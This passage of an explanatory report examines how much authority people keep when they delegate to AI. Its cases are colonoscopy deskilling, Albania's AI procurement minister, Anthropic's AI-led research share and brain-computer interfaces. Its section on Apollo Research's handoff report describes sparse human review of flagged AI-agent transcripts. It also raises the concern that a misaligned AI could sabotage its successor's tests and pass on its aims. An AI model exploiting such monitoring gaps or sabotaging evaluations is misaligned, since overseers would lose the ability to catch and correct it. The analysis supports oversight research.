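Researchers can measure dependence more directly by taking the AI away. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did something close to this at four Polish colonoscopy centres, where doctors had begun using software that points out possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

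According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors carried out 1,443 of these examinations. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

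The change in detection may still have another cause. The researchers didn't assign doctors at random to use AI or avoid it, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been changing anyway. All 19 doctors worked in one country, and in a group that small, a few who performed poorly for three months for other reasons could affect the result. The review calls the finding an early signal, which seems right.

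*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, another review, reports that randomised trials have consistently found that doctors detect more growths with AI software, especially very small ones, though it is unclear whether this prevents deaths. A hospital could therefore detect more growths while using the software, even as its doctors became worse at working without it.

Sharma and colleagues wouldn't necessarily count a lost skill as disempowerment. They give the example of people who can't navigate by the stars but have GPS. The skill still matters for human agency, though, because it determines how well people can manage without the AI. The hospital can switch the software off at any time, but if the Polish estimate is right, its doctors would then find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 than they did before they had the software, at least until they recovered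 their old skill.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar called Diella as the minister for public procurement. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on the government's website. According to the Greek news site Reporter, Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, but the government had given no details of human oversight.

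Diella's actual role seems to have been much more modest. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that officials would not leave procurement entirely to Diella. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an undated government notice, reports that the human economy minister hoped to introduce AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, which suggests that AI wasn't yet awarding contracts when she spoke. In November 2026, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, Diella presented a new procurement system in a video message, which is closer to a spokesperson's job than a minister's.

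The presidential decree that appointed the government made Rama legally responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella. Voters therefore knew whom to blame, but it was less clear who would answer for a particular contract that Diella awarded wrongly. The opposition called Diella's appointment unconstitutional.

Rama's main argument was that Diella has no personal interests, but the people around it do. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. By its first anniversary, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built it over alleged rigging of tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). These allegations are about people and don't show that Diella ever chose the wrong winner. But they show why an AI that can't take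 a bribe isn't enough to prevent corruption, since someone still has to write its criteria and supply its data.

In November 2026 Rama announced a second procurement AI, called Gjoni. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he also said that anyone with concerns could check the process manually, whereas the original idea was for it to be "closed off on Diella's screen."

### What "leads" means at Anthropic

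Anthropic says it delegates much more of its own research to AI. In September 2026 it published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

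Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. When Claude leads work (AL4), a person still asks for it and supervises it. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) sensibly keeps the verb in quotation marks, because a reader could easily take it to mean that Claude runs a quarter of the company's research.

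Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, which it based on internal records such as Slack messages. Records have an advantage over surveying staff. METR (2026) had found that a survey in one of Anthropic's earlier reports provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. But Claude may misjudge how much of a task it did, and records can miss decisions made in person. The share also doesn't show whether the work Claude leads includes choosing what to study next or is mostly debugging. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators see its internal data.

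People can let an AI do more of the work without giving it more say over the aims. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of the decisions about how to do it to Claude. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, who are also the people best able to notice a mistake.

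### Apollo Research's warning on handoff

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants companies to report more than the amount of work they delegate. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) distinguish between letting AI do research, letting it review the work of other AIs, and letting it decide what to research or release. They fear that a misaligned AI in this position could sabotage the tests of its successor and pass on its own aims.

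Companies have already delegated most of the review of AI agents' work to automatic systems. About 30,000 AI agents were working at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. An automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work a week, and about 50 of those reached a person. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people read at most about one transcript in a million.

The share of serious problems that people catch depends largely on how well the AI systems choose the 50 transcripts. Suppose the systems flag 90 per cent of serious problems, and a person who reads a transcript recognises 90 per cent of the problems in it. If the 50 were a random sample of the flagged transcripts, people would catch about 1 serious problem in 2,500. If the 50 always included every serious problem that the systems had flagged, people would catch 81 per cent. The published figures don't show which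 case is closer to the truth.

For this reason, Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies plant flaws and report how many get past both the AI monitors and the people. American airports test their security staff similarly by adding fake weapons to X-ray images. Companies would also report how quickly they deal with problems. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Companies would also list the decisions they reserve for people and report how often those people reject deliberately bad proposals from an AI.

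The proposals are good, but the report's summary overstates how far handoff has gone. It says companies increasingly hand off decisions about safety and release, while the main text says people still set the general direction and make those decisions. The summary also says companies expect to complete handoff in 2027 or 2028. By the report's own definition, that would require AIs to have both the ability and the authority to do everything without people, and a company could build an AI with the ability but withhold the authority. Apollo also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it develops a product for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026).

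### Why usage records can't settle the question

The table applies the three questions about agency to the four cases.

| Case | Who set the aims? | Who could overrule the AI? | Has anyone reversed it, or could they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Users, though some asked Claude what was right | Users, who seldom objected in the worst cases | Users can stop asking, but can't unsend a message |
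| Colonoscopy | Doctors and hospitals | The doctor, at every examination | Hospitals can switch it off, perhaps at a cost to patients |
| Diella | The Albanian government | Officials, under rules that were unclear at first | Partly, if Rama's manual checks go ahead |
| Anthropic's research | Anthropic's staff | The staff who supervise Claude | Not so far, and doing so would slow the company down |

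People kept the formal power to overrule the AI in all four cases, as far as anyone has shown. Whether they could use it is harder to establish, and counting how often they do so doesn't help much. Suppose the mayor of the port city receives recommendations from an AI that is right with probability $p$, and she notices a fraction $d$ of its mistakes. If she accepts everything else, she accepts a share

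$$1 - (1-p)\,d$$

of its recommendations. If the AI is right 98 per cent of the time and she catches nine mistakes out of ten, she accepts 98.2 per cent. A mayor who signs everything without reading it accepts 100 per cent, so over a hundred decisions the two records would differ by about two entries. If the AI improved until it was right 99.9 per cent of the time, the careful mayor would refuse about once in 1,100 decisions. The better the AI, the less its usage records reveal about whether anyone is checking it.

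The records also don't show what would have happened if she had refused. *Types of Handoff to AIs* uses the term "decision handoff" for cases where AIs make the decisions in practice and people go along with them, even if the people would get their way if they objected. A comment under the post describes a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI's briefings. In that case, a log of who signed each order would show no delegation.

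Other evidence could distinguish the possibilities. Laws and company rules show whether authority has been transferred, because they determine whose decision takes effect when a person and an AI disagree. Planting mistakes in the AI's work shows whether people are checking it. Switching the AI off for a while shows how much they depend on it. Of the four cases, only the colonoscopy study measured anything like this. A comment on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* warns that people's reviews can sound competent long after they have lost the ability to do the work themselves. A good test would therefore have the mayor's staff plan a quarantine without first seeing the AI's plan.

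## Trials of brain implants and human-AI teams

A mayor who can't plan a quarantine without her AI could practise working alone, or seek a closer connection to the AI so that she can follow what it is doing. Supporters of merger hope that brain implants will eventually provide that connection. By October 2026, only about a hundred people had received an implanted brain-computer interface in a clinical trial, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Nearly all of them were paralysed or had lost their speech, so the trials mainly show how well implants restore lost abilities. Most of the evidence on whether people and AI do better together comes from people using ordinary screens.

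### From neurons to a cursor

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses. When someone tries to move a hand, neurons in the part of the brain that controls movement change how often they fire, even if an injury stops the message from reaching the hand. An implant turns this activity into a command.

1. Electrodes pick up small changes in voltage near the neurons.
2. A chip amplifies the signal and counts the pulses at each electrode in short slices of time, such as a fiftieth of a second.
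3. A program called a decoder converts the counts into an intended movement or sound.
4. A computer carries out the command, for example by moving a cursor.

The simplest decoder is a multiplication:

$$\mathbf{v} = W\mathbf{x}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of pulse counts, $\mathbf{v}$ is the speed and direction of the cursor, and $W$ is a table of weights. To find the weights, researchers record the counts while the user imagines following a moving dot, so they know which movement the user intended. The signals drift over time, so the decoder needs regular adjustment. Neuralink hopes to reduce this work by learning from over 50,000 hours of recordings. According to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, the company transferred one participant's model to another participant and changed only 1 per cent of the weights, and the model still outperformed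 the second participant's existing decoder.

Speech decoders estimate which sounds a person is trying to make, and a language model then picks the most likely words. A small part of each sentence therefore comes from the statistics of English rather than from the speaker.

Writing to the brain means passing current or ultrasound into tissue so that neurons fire more or less. It is more common than reading, since over a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve. But each electrode affects many neurons at once, and nobody knows which pattern of stimulation would give someone a new skill. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a pattern copied from a pianist's brain would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles and way of correcting mistakes, so stimulation might speed up practice but couldn't replace it. Jiang leaves open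 whether a device could write purely factual knowledge.

### The trials so far

The table compares four devices, in order of how close the electrodes are to the neurons.

| Device | Where the electrodes are | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's N1 | Threads in the brain | Over 30 by November 2026 | Cursor control as fast as a mouse; typing at up to 40 words a minute |
| Speech implant at the University of California, Davis | In the brain | One man, followed for nearly two years | 56 words a minute |
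| NEO, from the Chinese company Neuracle | Outside the brain's outer membrane | 36 before approval | Better grip with a powered glove |
| Synchron's Stentrode | In a blood vessel beside the brain | Ten in its first two trials | Clicks and menu choices |

Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports the company's own figures for its cursor test. An able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits a second, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Several participants with implants reached this range, and one exceeded it in his first week. People accept surgery because devices outside the skull are much slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, users managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second with a headband and about 5 to 6 with a mouse.

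Most of the threads in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, slipped out of place within weeks. Engineers recovered much of his cursor control by changing the decoder. The company says that signals improved in 18 of the next 20 participants and that the device has caused no serious harm. The published evidence is better for an older academic implant, tested in the BrainGate trials. In 2023 researchers reported 68 device-related problems among 14 people over more than 12,000 days, six of them serious, but no brain infections and no deaths or lasting disability from the device.

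In November 2026 the American regulator, the FDA, let Neuralink begin a "pivotal" trial for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body (Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026)). This permission is not approval to sell the implant, and Neuralink hadn't announced the trial's size or length, according to Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Paradromics, which makes a competing implant with many electrodes, got permission a year earlier for a speech trial, starting with two people.

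Academic speech implants have the best evidence of everyday use. Nicholas Card and colleagues at UC Davis reported in 2025 that a man with ALS had used his implant for more than 3,800 hours at home, kept a full-time job and produced nearly two million words. In tests where he tried to say words shown on a screen, the decoder got over 99 per cent of them right. In ordinary use, he rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct. The implant has greatly improved his communication, but at 56 words a minute he still speaks at about a third of normal speed.

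In March 2026, China became the first country to approve an implantable brain-computer interface for sale. A surgeon in Shanghai implanted the first commercial device in July, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026). People's Daily Online's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use* reports that all trial participants gripped better to some degree. But state media have an interest in reporting success, and practice alone can improve a weak grip. The approval covers only people who can still use their upper arms to some extent, according to Bloomberg's account as relayed by Liberal.gr. A second Chinese device, from NeuroXess, entered a fast-track review in July (Qi (2026), in *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*). The American devices are still only in trials, according to El Cronista's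 *China BEATS ELON MUSK and approves the NEO brain implant*.

### Whose movements and whose words

Implant users generally say that control feels natural. One Neuralink participant said of a new decoder that the cursor "just glided where I wanted it to go". That feeling is some evidence that the user is in control, but software that guesses the target could produce it too.

Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a paralysed man this kind of help in 2025. He wore an electrode cap, and an AI "copilot" inferred what he was trying to do. With the copilot, he did 3.9 times as well at hitting targets with a cursor, and he moved blocks with a robotic arm, which he couldn't do without it. He chose the blocks, and the AI handled much of the movement. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, accepts such copilots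 as a temporary solution but argues that they reduce people's agency, because nobody who can move wants to give up control of their body permanently. Angle runs Paradromics, so he also has a commercial interest. People differ in how much of an action they want to do themselves, and a copilot whose help they could reduce would suit more of them.

Authorship is less clear when an AI suggests a person's words. Bradford Smith, the first person with ALS to receive Neuralink's device, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 about a chat program that listened to conversations and offered him replies. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith picked the program's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots. The AI wrote the joke, but Smith chose it and his friend heard it in a copy of his voice. Most people would probably call it his reply. That would be harder to say if he had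 accepted the first suggestion because typing an alternative took too long.

Neuralink has since connected an implant directly to xAI's Grok so that a user can give orders to an AI agent. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) says the company tried this with one participant and has published no accuracy figures. In the same tests, software replaced a physical button by detecting when the user wanted to speak. This helps someone who is losing the strength to press a button, but it also means the software determines when a thought is treated as a message.

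In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford decoded sentences that four people only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy, and could sometimes pick up numbers that participants were counting silently. To keep private thoughts private, they added a password that the user had to imagine first, which the system recognised more than 98 per cent of the time. Jiang points out more generally that detecting a word in someone's brain activity does not show that they chose to express it, since they may have decided against saying it.

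Devices that write to the brain raise a harder problem because they can change what their users want. The neurologist Eran Klein and colleagues interviewed people whose implants stimulated their brains to treat depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and one wondered how much of him was still himself. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 minutes of ultrasound reduced opioid users' cravings for up to 90 days, though it had few participants and no placebo group. The participants wanted to crave the drug less, so a treatment that worked would have given them more control over their lives. But changing what a user wants could also stop them from objecting to the device.

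### Users whose device maker left

More than 350 people received the Argus II, a retinal implant from the American company Second Sight that gave blind people a rough pattern of light and dark. The company stopped making it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. Reporters from IEEE Spectrum found users who couldn't get repairs, including one who needed a brain scan and couldn't find anyone at the company to tell his doctors whether it was safe. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) says that all patients with such implants remain legally blind, and that some still have the abandoned hardware in their eyes.

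Markus Möllmann-Bohle had an implant that controlled severe headaches. When its maker collapsed in 2019, he was able to keep it working himself because he was an electrical engineer. Rita Leggett had to give up an epilepsy implant that worked. These patients all kept the legal right to decide about their own bodies, but that right was of limited use without spare parts, software or a surgeon. An official who had merged with an AI would depend on her supplier even more, since she would need a working AI service as well as the implant.

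### What Merge Labs proposes

Sam Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and others. The company aims to combine biological and artificial intelligence without putting implants into brain tissue. It plans to use molecules instead of electrodes and to carry the signals by ultrasound. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company is thinking "in decades rather than years".

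Ultrasound measures brain activity indirectly, since active neurons draw more blood and moving blood changes the echo. Before some of its founders started Merge, the non-profit Forest Neurotech used this method to detect signals related to hearing in people with brain injuries. The method can therefore detect something useful, but Infobae reports that Merge hasn't announced any application. Blood responds more slowly than neurons, which is a serious problem for a fast interface. The skull also distorts the waves, so the hardware may still have to sit beneath it. Avvenire reports that solid results are more than ten years away. If Kokotajlo is right that AI research could be fully automated around the end of 2028, Merge's technology would arrive far too late to help people keep up.

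### Musk's bandwidth argument

Musk thinks people will fall behind AI because they communicate too slowly. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in 2018, and he described Neuralink's long-term purpose as creating a faster link with AI. The argument assumes that people can form thoughts much faster than they can type them.

Zheng and Meister argue that people process information at only about 10 bits a second, and that the fingers don't seem to be the cause of the limit. A fast typist produces two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, so he takes in about 12 bits a second before making a move. Memory champions and video-game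 players have similar rates. The eyes and other senses collect about a billion bits a second, nearly all of which the brain discards.

Suppose an AI writes 75 words a second, a realistic speed for a commercial system. In an hour it writes 270,000 words. At 10 bits a second, a person would need

$$\frac{270{,}000 \times 5 \times 1}{10} = 135{,}000 \text{ seconds} = 37.5 \text{ hours}$$

to take them in, or most of a working week. A thousand copies of the AI would produce over four years of reading in that hour, without breaks for sleep. An interface ten times as fast wouldn't help if the limit is in the brain. Zheng and Meister expect Musk's brain to exchange about 10 bits a second with a computer, for which a telephone would be enough.

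The figure of 10 bits a second is rounded, and their table of measurements includes 28 to 45 bits a second for reading. At those rates, the hour of text would take 8 to 13 hours to read. At 238 words a minute, the normal reading speed given in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), it would take about 19 hours, so the conclusion holds at all of these speeds.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raise a more basic objection, that the estimate covers only deliberate choices. They say the unconscious control of movement uses most of the nervous system's neurons and carries much more information. Sauerbrei still called the result for conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Their point supports the case for better artificial limbs more than it supports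 Musk's case, because an official checking an AI's plan is doing deliberate work.

Angle replies that people care about experience as well as decisions. Choosing between two basketball hoops takes one bit, but most of the fun is in throwing the ball. He adds that a slow stream of choices may need a detailed recording, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Patients' wishes support him. The retired surgeon in *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* wanted to talk effortlessly to his family and convey emotion, and a count of bits is a poor measure of either.

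The strongest remaining case for Musk's argument is that people may form plans faster than they can express them. Jiang considers this an open question, though he doubts that the brain forms intentions thousands of times faster than the body can express them. Current implants are too slow to test this, since the Davis speech implant produces under 5 bits a second when its output is measured the way a typist's is.

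Bandwidth also isn't the same as authority. A mayor needs only one bit to reject a plan, and the difficulty is knowing when to.

### Do people and AI work better together?

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, from 2020 to mid-2023, that compared human-AI teams with people alone and AI alone. On average, the teams did clearly better than people alone but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to fall short of the stronger partner in tasks that involved making decisions, and did better in tasks that involved creating things. Teams did better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person, but worse when it was the AI.

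Most of those experiments used older AI, but newer ones show similar problems.

- In a 2025 study by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors planning treatment scored about 43 per cent with GPT-4 and 36 without it. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it.
- Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public invented medical problems. The AI models alone named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time, but people using them did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people without them. Many left out important symptoms or ignored good suggestions.
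- METR found in 2025 that AI tools made 16 experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, though they thought it had made them faster. A repeat with newer tools suggested a speed-up, but METR distrusted it because some programmers wouldn't do tasks without AI.
- In a Swedish trial of over 100,000 women, radiologists with AI did at least as well at breast screening as the usual pair of radiologists, with 44 per cent less reading. The trial didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show what the radiologists added.

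Most of these teams went wrong in judging which symptoms mattered or when to believe the answer. An implant could let users describe a symptom faster, but it wouldn't by itself improve those judgments.

### Chess and the value of a second opinion

After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player uses a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament of this kind against grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust in which position. For some years, teams of humans and computers could beat the best programs.

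The advantage faded as the programs improved. Correspondence chess players may still use computers, and nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. A person may occasionally find a better line than the program does, but someone who simply played the program's moves would be very hard to beat.

A simple calculation shows why a partner's value can disappear. Suppose an AI is right with probability $p$. A person reviewing its answers corrects a share $d$ of its mistakes, but also spoils a share $f$ of its right answers. The team is right with probability

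$$p(1-f) + (1-p)d$$

which is higher than $p$ only if

$$\frac{d}{f} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's mistakes and spoils 5 per cent of its right answers. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, she raises its score to 86 per cent, but if it is right 99 per cent of the time, the same reviewer lowers its score to under 95 per cent. To improve the better AI's score, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely to correct a mistake as to spoil a right answer.

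This is still possible if she knows something that the AI doesn't, or makes different mistakes. In 2025 Nikolas Zöller and colleagues combined diagnoses from doctors and five language models on more than 2,000 cases. The mixed groups beat groups of only doctors or only models, partly because one side often had the right answer when the other missed it. A fixed rule combined their lists of diagnoses, so nobody had to decide whom to trust.

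Chess players also agree on what counts as winning, but a quarantine involves the kind of choice between values that Dahl described. Because of that choice, the mayor would still have a reason to make the decision even if the mayor could not improve the AI's forecast of the epidemic.
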